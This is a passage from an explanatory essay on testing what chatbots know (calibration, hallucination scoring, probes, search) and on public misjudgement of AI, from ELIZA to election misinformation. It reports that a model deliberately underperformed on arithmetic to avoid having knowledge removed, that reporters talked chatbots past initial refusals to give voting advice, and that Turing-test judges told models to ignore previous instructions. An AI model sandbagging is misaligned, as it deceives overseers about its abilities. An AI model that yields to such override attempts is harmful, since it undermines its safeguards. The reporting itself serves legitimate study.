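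### Step 2: Ask in other words, in reverse and about consequences

Someone who knows a fact can usually produce it however the question is asked. Calderon and colleagues turned this idea into a strict test. They asked a model four questions about each fact, two in the order of the original text and two in reverse, and had it answer each question eight times. They counted a fact as known only if most of the gradable answers to each of the four questions were right.

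Rewording the questions made no significant difference in any of the 104 comparisons. This suggests that models are now less prone to the old problem of answering "Berlin" to one wording of a question and "Hamburg" to another, at least when the question is clear. The direction of the question still mattered, in a milder form of the reversal curse. Without thinking, GPT-5 could recall 83% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the original order, but only 74% when the order was reversed.

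A tester can also reorder the options in a multiple-choice question. Artificial Analysis's AA-Symmetry test checks whether a model's decision stays consistent when the options are moved or reworded, or when the question is negated. A model that prefers option A whatever it contains will fail.

A more demanding test is to ask what follows from a fact. If a model says that a novelist died in 1912, the tester can ask whether she could have reviewed a book from 1920 or lived through the First World War. A model that had stored only a sentence about her death might get these wrong. But the questions also require other facts and a step of reasoning, so a mistake doesn't show which part failed. Consistent answers don't show that the date is correct, either.

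### Step 3: Compare confidence with accuracy

A well-calibrated model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. To check this, researchers group a model's answers by confidence and calculate each group's accuracy. If it gives 50 answers with 90% confidence and 35 are right, its accuracy for that group is 70%, so it is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic did the best-known early study, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They had models answer a question and then estimate the probability that the answer was true. Large models did this fairly well when the question was suitably formatted. The researchers also trained models to predict whether they would be able to answer a question. This ability partly carried over to new kinds of questions, but the predicted probabilities matched the models' actual accuracy less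 closely.

Post-training can damage calibration. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI tested the model on multiple-choice exam questions before and after post-training. The average gap between confidence and accuracy grew from 0.7 to 7.4 percentage points.

Calibration can show whether a model distinguishes what it knows from what it is guessing, but a well-calibrated model may still know very little. A model that answers true-or-false questions by tossing a coin, and always reports 50% confidence, is perfectly calibrated but knows none of the answers.

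A chatbot also reveals its confidence by answering or declining. Before each question in AA-Omniscience, the prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident, because declining is better than being wrong. The test's hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the cases in which the model didn't give the right one:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partially correct + declined).

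In October 2026, this rate was 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). So despite the instruction, two of the strongest models gave a wrong answer in half the cases where they didn't have the right one.

### Why models make things up

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date in each of three attempts.

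Their explanation begins with pretraining. A model can learn to spell because spelling follows patterns, but no pattern connects a person's name to a birthday. The model learns from text that a date follows "was born on". If it has little information about which date, it will produce a plausible one, even if every sentence in its training data is true.

Kalai and colleagues make this precise by comparing two tasks, producing true statements and recognising them. Suppose there are V valid statements and E false ones that sound equally plausible. We can use the model to sort statements by accepting those to which it gives a probability above 1/E. The test for this sorting consists half of true statements and half of false ones chosen at random. For a well-calibrated model, they prove that roughly

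rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of sorting errors − V/E.

If a model has no information about a person's birthday, it gives each date a probability of 1/365, ignoring leap years. This is below the threshold of 1/364, set by the 364 wrong dates, so the model rejects every date. It therefore classifies all the false dates correctly and all the true ones incorrectly. True dates make up half the test, so its error rate is 0.5. The formula then gives the share of the model's outputs that are false as at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%, which is also how often a random date would be wrong.

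The same reasoning applies to facts that appear only once in the training data. If that is true of 20% of the birthdays in the data, Kalai and colleagues expect a base model to make up at least 20% of birthdays.

Making up a stranger's birthday is not good evidence that a model lacks understanding, because a person who had to name a date would usually be wrong too. But most people would say they didn't know if they could. Base models rarely do, because people rarely write that they don't know a stranger's birthday. Post-training could teach chatbots to say they don't know, but Kalai and colleagues think the usual tests discourage this. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing.

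### How to score a guess

Suppose models A and B each get 100 questions. A answers 60 correctly and 40 incorrectly. B answers 50 correctly and 10 incorrectly, and declines the other 40. A has the higher accuracy, 60% to 50%. But if each correct answer adds a point and each error subtracts one, B scores 40 and A scores 20.

The two models may know exactly the same facts. If A had guessed on the 40 questions that B declined and got 10 of them right, we would see these scores. A test that counts only right answers would then rank A higher for guessing. SimpleQA Verified uses a compromise, which combines the share of all questions answered correctly with the share of attempted questions answered correctly:

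score = 2 × right / (questions + attempts).

This gives A 60% and B 62.5%, so it rewards B's caution only slightly.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating in each question how sure the model should be before it answers. If the required confidence is t, a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). A model whose answer has a probability p of being right can then expect to score

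p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. An error costs 1 point if t is 50%, 3 points if it is 75% and 9 points if it is 90%. (Their paper gives 2 points for 75%, but the formula gives 3.)

The table shows scores under these penalties for A and B, and for two real models on AA-Omniscience v1.1. Claude Fable 5.2 gives about 12 wrong answers per 100 questions and Gemini 4 Carbon gives between 4 and 5, so the real models' scores in the last two rows are approximate.

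| Cost of an error | Confidence needed | Model A | Model B | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 50 | 79 | 58 |
| 1 | 50% | 20 | 40 | 67 | 54 |
| 3 | 75% | −60 | 20 | 43 | 44 |
| 9 | 90% | −300 | −40 | −29 | 17 |

Fable 5.2 clearly knows more, but Gemini 4 Carbon would be the better choice if mistakes were very harmful. Fable 5.2's results also imply that when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more than half the time instead of declining. The comparison is a little unfair to Fable 5.2, because the prompt didn't say that an error would lose 9 points. A model that can follow such an instruction might have declined more often, and the main reason to state the penalty is to find out whether it would.

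Leading models differ widely in how often they hallucinate, which supports the view that guessing depends a lot on how developers train them. The difference doesn't show that benchmarks are to blame, since developers may also want chatbots to be helpful, and users may prefer an answer to a refusal.

Penalizing wrong answers can reward models for declining too often. Jackson and colleagues note that a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have put it fourth in their first ranking. The hallucination rate is even easier to lower by declining. On an earlier leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the tiny model MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. Testers should therefore report right, wrong and declined answers separately.

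### Step 4: Look for knowledge the model doesn't state

A model may have information that it doesn't put into its answers. Zorik Gekhman and colleagues tried to measure this in *Inside-Out* (2025). They took 1,000 answers to each question from each of three open models and paired right answers with wrong ones. They measured knowledge as the share of pairs in which a scoring method gave the right answer the higher score. For example, two right answers and five wrong ones make ten pairs, and a method that ranks eight of them correctly gets 0.8.

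"Inside-Out: Hidden Factual Knowledge in LLMs" compared scores based on a model's output, such as the probability it gives to an answer, with scores from a probe of its internal activity. The probe did better by a relative 40% on average. In some cases, the probe ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones even though the model hadn't produced the right answer once in 1,000 attempts.

This is good evidence that the models encode information they don't use in their output. It is less clear that this information is knowledge. Researchers train the probe on right and wrong answers, so it may partly learn what makes an answer plausible. Truth probes also often fail on sentences unlike those they were trained on. The method requires access to the model's internal activity, which companies seldom give outsiders.

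Calderon and colleagues test whether a model has stored a fact using only the model's answers. They give it a Wikipedia passage of about 100 words that stops just before a name or date. If the model usually completes the passage correctly, they count the fact as stored. They then ask ordinary questions about the fact without the passage. For the strongest models, recall was worst for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from popular Wikipedia pages and 94.5% of those from rarely visited ones. Without thinking, it could recall 85% of the stored facts from the popular pages but only 63% of those from the rarely visited ones.

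When GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro could think before answering, the share of facts they had stored but couldn't recall fell to 11–12%. Their answers also became more consistent, which suggests that thinking didn't help simply by producing more varied guesses. It helped much less with facts they hadn't stored, recovering at most 20% of them. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps models find what they already have. They suspect that what looks like hidden knowledge in a probe may often be a fact the model would state if given the right prompt.

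In the passage test, a model might still guess some names from clues in the passage, although the researchers tried to exclude such names. Continuing a familiar passage is also what one would expect from a program that only manipulates text. A model gives better evidence of knowledge when it recalls the fact in answer to differently worded and reversed questions.

### Step 5: Use new or private questions

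If a test's questions and answers are in the training data, a model can repeat the answers. For reasoning tests, testers usually solve this by writing new problems. That works less well for factual knowledge, because a model can't know a fact that appeared nowhere in its training data. Testers instead need to write new questions about facts that the training data contains.

Keeping questions private helps too. Artificial Analysis publishes some of the AA-Omniscience questions and withholds the rest, so it can look for signs of leaks. Models that had memorised the public questions should do better on them, but across 86 models the average score was 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. The models also ranked in almost the same order on both sets. Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its overall index of model ability on tests with private questions or withheld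 answers.

An average across models can hide a single model that has seen the answers. Private questions don't stay entirely private, because a tester who uses a company's servers has to send the questions there. If both sets of questions contain facts from the same well-known sources, equal scores can't show how flexibly a model uses those facts.

Researchers have more control when they train the model themselves. Millière and Buckner describe an experiment in which models saw only sentences where the verb came right after the subject. The models still made the verb agree with the subject when many words separated them, so they couldn't have been copying examples of long-distance agreement. But training a large commercial chatbot from scratch for this kind of test is too expensive.

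### Step 6: Turn search off, then on

To test what a chatbot's model has stored, the tester has to turn off search and access to any saved files. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) includes a test of this kind, with questions that reflect what many users want to know. The answers are all in Wikipedia, which was probably in the models' training data, and each question either has an answer that doesn't change or specifies a date.

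Asking the same questions with search turned on tests the whole product. Comparing the scores with search on and off shows how much looking things up helps. The program around the model, called the harness, can affect the result in other ways because, as van Duijn and colleagues note, it also constructs prompts and manages stored information. It is therefore best to change only one setting at a time. Outsiders also have to trust that the company has turned search off.

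A tester can check whether a model is answering from memory or from a document. If a document says that Austria's capital is Graz, a model asked what the document says should answer "Graz". A model asked for the real capital should answer "Vienna" and perhaps point out the mistake. A model that always repeats the document would score well on accurate documents without using any knowledge of its own.

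However, memory and search aren't entirely separate. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model needs to understand a question's context and abbreviations to search well. Search doesn't eliminate guessing either, because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, a test that counts only right answers still rewards making up an answer when a search finds nothing useful.

### The horse that seemed to do arithmetic

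In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse called Clever Hans became famous for answering arithmetic questions by tapping a hoof. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten, seems to have believed that Hans could calculate, and a commission of experts found no trick. Then the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask Hans questions whose answers they didn't know, and Hans nearly always failed. Hans had been watching the questioner, who leaned forward slightly as the tapping began and made another tiny movement when Hans reached the right number.

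A user who asks a chatbot "Are you sure?" after each wrong answer, and stops after the right one, supplies much of the knowledge being tested, as does a researcher who keeps rewriting a prompt until the expected answer appears. To prevent this, someone who doesn't know the answers should ask the questions, or the tester should fix the wording and the number of attempts in advance.

Hans did have an impressive ability, reading tiny movements, but it wasn't the one people thought they were testing. Melanie Mitchell calls AI an "alien intelligence" and thinks that researchers can learn how to test it from psychologists who study babies and animals, according to Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026). She lays out six principles for doing so. Her advice is roughly that researchers should:

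- watch for their own tendency to see a human mind behind human-like behaviour
- doubt their favourite explanation, and run controls that could prove it wrong
- vary the test material to see whether the ability holds up
- distinguish performance from competence, and ask what mechanism produced a result
- study the kinds of errors a system makes, because they may reveal more than its successes
- repeat other people's experiments, and value negative results.

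An experiment with babies shows why controls and repetition matter. In 2007, babies watched one wooden shape help another up a hill and a third push it back down. Most then reached for the helper, which suggested that babies judge behaviour as good or bad before they can talk. Another team later noticed that the climber bounced at the top after being helped. When they made it bounce after being pushed down instead, babies tended to choose the shape that had pushed it. In 2024, a much larger study of about a thousand babies found no preference for the helper.

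AI researchers could scrutinize models' successes and failures equally. When language models scored lower on altered school problems, some researchers concluded that the models can't reason, but that conclusion looked much weaker after other researchers repeated the analysis.

### Why a wrong answer doesn't prove ignorance

A model may answer wrongly because of the prompt rather than a lack of knowledge. For example, GPT-4's score on base-9 arithmetic more than doubled when the prompt included worked examples. A model may also refuse a harmless question that resembles a forbidden one. Millière and Buckner recommend that researchers state exactly which ability a test is meant to measure and what else the task demands, so that they can check those other demands separately.

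Models can also score below their ability without disclosing it. Apollo Research reported in *Frontier Models are Capable of In-context Scheming* (December 2024) that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got many more arithmetic questions wrong after reading that a score above 50% would lead its developers to remove some of its knowledge. A low score therefore may not show what a model could do in other circumstances.

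We can reasonably conclude that a model doesn't know a fact if it can't answer a question about it in any wording, even after thinking, can't complete the passage where the fact appears, and does no better than chance when choosing the answer from a list. A general ability such as reasoning is harder to rule out, because there are always more ways to test for it.

### What each method can and cannot show

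| Method | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Short questions without search | How many facts of a certain kind a model can state | Whether it can use them, or whether a right answer was a guess |
| Rewording, reversing and asking about consequences | Whether an answer depends on the form of the question, and whether related answers fit together | Whether consistent answers are true, or which step caused an error |
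| Comparing confidence with accuracy | Whether a model can tell what it knows from what it is guessing | How much it knows |
| Probes and passages to complete | Whether it may have stored a fact that it doesn't state | Whether it can use that fact, or understands it |
| New or private questions | Whether memorised test answers explain a score | Whether a model has a general method or has seen very similar questions |
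| Testing with search off and on | How much comes from the model's memory and how much from looking things up | How reliable the product will be when a search finds nothing useful |

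## Whether the public is being fooled

Hardly any users test a chatbot this carefully. Most judge it by how its answers read, which is why Russell warned that good prose would fool them. Whether people are being fooled is a separate question from whether chatbots understand anything. People are right to trust a pocket calculator even though it understands nothing, and they would be wrong to rely on a brilliant surgeon for tax advice.

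### ELIZA and the secretary

The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum ran into this problem in the 1960s with ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. *ELIZA* (Weizenbaum, 1966) explains that the program searches the user's sentence for keywords and picks the highest-ranked one. Each keyword comes with templates for splitting the sentence and rules for building a reply from the pieces. Given "It seems that you hate me", the program finds "you" and "me", keeps the words between them, swaps the pronouns and adds a stock opening to produce "What makes you think I hate you". It would do the same if another word replaced "hate". If it finds no keyword, it makes an empty remark or returns to something the user typed earlier.

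The best-known version of ELIZA imitated a psychotherapist. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the therapist knows what boats are and has a reason for asking. Users made the same assumption about ELIZA, so they read into its replies an understanding that the program didn't have.

Weizenbaum found it very hard to convince some users of ELIZA that no human was replying. His secretary knew it was a program, because she had watched him write it for months, but after typing a few sentences to it she asked him to leave the room. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) quotes his later conclusion that brief contact with a simple program could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The tendency to read understanding into a program's words is now called the ELIZA effect.

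The secretary's request for privacy is weaker evidence of delusion than Weizenbaum thought. People also want privacy when they write in a diary, without believing that the diary understands them. Others did draw false conclusions about ELIZA. Weizenbaum's friend Floyd (2023) reports in *From Joseph Weizenbaum to ChatGPT* that practising psychotherapists believed an improved version could automate therapy, and that many people thought the program could be extended to understand language in general.

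Weizenbaum expected a chat program's magic to disappear once people saw how it worked. He was right about ELIZA, because anyone can follow its rules and see that they contain almost nothing about the world. Floyd points out that no such explanation is available for ChatGPT. Researchers looking inside language models have sometimes found more than they expected, such as a record of a game board. ELIZA proves that people can have a strong impression that a program understands when it doesn't, but not that this impression is always wrong.

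### The engineer who thought LaMDA was sentient

In June 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA had become sentient. Prater (2022) reported in *Google employee reportedly put on leave after claiming chatbot became sentient* that Google put him on leave after he published transcripts of his conversations with LaMDA. Google later dismissed him. A company spokesman quoted by BigDATAwire (2022) said there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient "(and lots of evidence against it)". Kahn (2022) wrote in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'* that if AI researchers could agree on one thing, it was that Lemoine was wrong.

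Lemoine's questions made agreement likely. In the published transcript, he told LaMDA that he assumed it wanted more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked if this was true. A program trained to give plausible replies tends to accept such an assumption, much as Clever Hans followed his questioners' cues.

Blaise Agüera y Arcas was among the executives who rejected the claim, although he had concluded from LaMDA a year earlier that prediction can produce intelligence. So someone can think that a chatbot understands a great deal and still think that people who believe it has feelings are fooling themselves.

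### What people think chatbots are

How many people share Lemoine's view depends on how pollsters ask. In 2023 the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Stephen Fleming asked 300 Americans to rate ChatGPT's capacity for conscious experience on a 100-point scale. Two-thirds rated it above the minimum, and frequent users tended to rate it higher. But that two-thirds includes everyone who thought consciousness very unlikely but didn't rule it out. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, the survey of AI researchers and the public, asked for probabilities instead. The median member of the public gave a 5% chance that an AI system with subjective experience existed by 2024, compared with 1% for researchers. Most people therefore seem unsure rather than convinced.

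Mistakes about how chatbots produce answers are more common. In 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, asked people what a chatbot does when asked a question. About 45% said it looks up an exact answer in a database, and 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses. Only 28% said it predicts the next words from learned patterns.

Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up its answers in a database will expect each answer to be either right or missing, and won't be prepared for an invented one. They will also expect the chatbot to fail at any problem that nobody has solved before. This misconception can therefore lead people to trust a chatbot's facts too much and its reasoning too little.

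### Passing for a person

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed testing whether a judge can tell a machine from a human by exchanging typed messages with both. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran 1,023 of these tests with 126 undergraduates and 158 people recruited online. The judge exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. In some tests, the researchers told the language model to play an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang, usually replies in fewer than five words and doesn't know much about the world.

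The table shows how often judges picked the program as the human. Guessing would give 50%.

| Program | Undergraduate judges | Online judges | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing the character | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| Llama 3.1, playing the character | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, no character | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no character | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no character | 17% | 25% | 21% |

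Playing the character doubled GPT-4.5's success without adding to its knowledge, so this test is a poor measure of understanding. Judges made small talk in 61% of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were unusually likely to be right when they chose a witness as human because it didn't know something, so to pass, a model has to avoid showing much of what it can do.

Jones and Bergen agree that the test measures how human a program seems, not its intelligence directly. They also argue that tricks of style can't fully explain the result, because the program had to seem more human than a real person each time. That is true, but the games had a median length of eight messages, which gave the real person little chance to stand out.

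Some judges picked ELIZA because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI, so its 23% does not prove that they were very gullible. Judges who knew a lot about language models or used chatbots often were not consistently better. The most successful judges said something bizarre to see how the witness would react, or told it to ignore its previous instructions.

These results matter for fraud and for friendships with strangers online. They matter less for people who use ChatGPT knowing it is a machine, because their main risk is believing a wrong answer.

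### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured that risk with 301 Americans. Each participant saw a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from school and professional exams, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

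The researchers compared these estimates with the models' confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models gave to their answers. When one right and one wrong answer were picked at random, the model was more confident in the right one about 75–78% of the time. People who read the model's normal explanations were more confident in the right one only 59–60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The probabilities contained information about which answers were doubtful, but it didn't reach the reader. On the multiple-choice questions, people also considerably overestimated how often the models were right.

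In another experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations. The long ones had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while a third kind gave only the answer and the model's confidence level. People trusted answers more when the explanation was longer, but they became no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. This is good evidence for part of Russell's warning, because the extra prose raised trust without giving people any better reason for it.

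The size of the problem in ordinary use is less certain, partly because all three models are old. The researchers also deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models got only 50–63% right. Someone who trusts a chatbot completely makes fewer mistakes when it is right 95% of the time, though the remaining errors may be harder to spot.

### What one answer suggests about the next

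Users also have to guess what else a chatbot can do. If a colleague can solve a hard calculus problem, we assume she can solve an easier one, and we're usually right because people tend to learn the easier material first. Models don't have to learn in that order.

Suppose one model can do only arithmetic. Its user notices this and gives it 100 arithmetic questions, and it gets them all right. A stronger model can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. Its user concludes that it is good at mathematics and gives it 100 questions of each of the three types, and it gets 200 of the 300 right. The stronger model can do more but gets a smaller share of its questions right, because its user wrongly inferred from its successes that it could be relied on for all three types.

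In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) use an example like this to explain why a better model can be worse in practice. They collected 18,972 judgements on questions from 79 kinds of task. Each participant estimated the chance that a model would answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could revise the estimate. Most random pairs of questions led to no revision. The revisions people did make were fairly predictable, but they often didn't match how the models performed. For instance, after seeing Llama 2 correctly track the positions of football players who swapped places, people became more confident that it could solve a nearly identical problem, which it got wrong.

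To compare models, the researchers scored how well people's expectations fitted each model's actual answers:

score = y·b + α(1 − y)(1 − b).

Here y is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, b is the probability people would give that it is right, and α sets how much a wrong answer matters. Dividing by the highest possible total puts the average score between 0 and 1. When right and wrong answers mattered equally, GPT-4 had the best score of eight models, 0.57. When α was 99, which suits someone who would use a model only if at least 99% sure its answer was right, GPT-4 came last.

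That reversal was small. GPT-4 scored 0.379 in the second comparison, and the best model, the much smaller Alpaca, scored 0.392. The researchers also predicted people's expectations with a program trained on the survey, which hadn't named any particular model. The result supports the cautious conclusion that people were no better at foreseeing GPT-4's mistakes than Alpaca's, even though GPT-4 was much more capable.

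### Wrong answers about voting

Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good had researchers ask seven AI products voters' questions, using wording from Google's most common search suggestions. The nonprofit's *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026) reports that, in an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained outdated or incorrect facts. In 5.9% of answers, the mistake could have led someone to miss a deadline, show up on the wrong day or skip a required step. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

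On voting questions, Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. Users find this kind of gap hard to foresee. Anthropic's best model leads a difficult test of stored facts, but voting deadlines change and vary by state, so a chatbot has to find the current rule for the right place. Spanish speakers got a refusal, an error or no answer to 32% of their voting questions, compared with 14% for the same questions in English.

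McQue (2026) reported the findings for NPR, the American public radio network, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*. NPR also ran a test in which reporters posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots whom to vote for. According to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), all five declined at first, but after two or three prompts, all except Google's Gemini listed candidates for the liberal and the conservative voter. In some of those prompts, the reporters said they were in a hurry.

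Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the nonprofit's study used a connection meant for developers. The nonprofit said it had also tested the ordinary website and found similar answers. Anthropic also said it had updated Claude's instructions on voting advice, and that only about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers. OpenAI said NPR's test was designed to get a particular response and didn't reflect how most voters use ChatGPT.

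Other studies also found many errors, but their figures aren't comparable. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, 2026) describes a study in which nearly a third of voting answers were incomplete or outdated, a broader category. In a 2024 test described in Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, experts rated about half of the answers inaccurate. The lower figure for 2026 may reflect better chatbots, easier questions or both.

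None of these tests followed real voters, so nobody knows how many acted on a wrong answer. But in a June 2026 poll that Anchor Change describes, 43% of voters who had used AI for political information, or might do so, said they would use it to check whether claims are true.

### The opposite mistake

People can also trust chatbots too little. In multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants saw the model's answer before giving their own, and they usually agreed with it. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time. They would have done slightly better by always accepting the model's answer, even with models that got only about half the questions right.

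A bad answer also affects people's opinions more than a good one. Vafa and colleagues used the program that predicts people's expectations to study this. They estimated a 46% chance that someone would change their mind about a second question after seeing a wrong answer, and 32% after seeing a right one. This can be reasonable, because failing an easy question is more informative than passing it. But it helps explain how one absurd reply about an elephant and a cat can convince people that a program knows nothing. Similarly, in 2015 the psychologist Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues found that people who had seen forecasting software make mistakes became less willing to use it, even when they had also seen it do better than a human.

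Professional forecasters have underestimated language models too. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt arranged a contest to forecast how well AI systems would do on a test of competition maths problems. The forecasters expected the best score in mid-2022 to be about 13%, but it was 50%.

Distrusting chatbots can leave people worse off if they turn to less reliable sources. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes a test in which NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard asked about false stories spread by foreign states. Chatbots mostly rejected the stories and did better than ordinary search results. The AI summaries above search results did worse than the results below them, although they too rejected the falsehoods most of the time. A voter who gave up chatbots for search after reading about the wrong deadlines might therefore see more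 propaganda.

Underrating a chatbot can also be dangerous, because someone who thinks it only predicts text and can't really do anything may see no harm in giving it passwords and internet access. Mythos 5's attack on a real software project shows why that would be a mistake, whatever the model believed.

### What helps people judge

In April 2023, the programmer Simon Willison argued in *We need to tell people ChatGPT will lie to them* that users needed to be told quickly and bluntly that chatbots make things up. He accepted that "lie" wrongly suggests an intention. He also found new uses for chatbots every day. A general warning corrects the idea that the computer knows everything, but it doesn't tell users which answers to doubt, so it may lower their trust in right and wrong answers alike.

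Stating uncertainty answer by answer works better. Steyvers and colleagues had the models begin their explanations with words such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and people trusted the answers more when the wording was more confident. When the researchers looked only at responses whose wording matched the model's actual confidence, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their confidence was closer to the models' real accuracy. The researchers selected these responses from existing ones and did not test a chatbot that always words its answers this way. Participants' own answers to the exam questions didn't improve, since knowing that an answer is doubtful doesn't supply the right one, though outside an experiment they could look it up.

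The method also depends on the model's confidence being well calibrated, which post-training can damage. It can fail on questions like those about voting, because a chatbot that has found last year's rules may present them without expressing uncertainty. For a registration deadline, a link to the state's election office is more useful than a statement of confidence.
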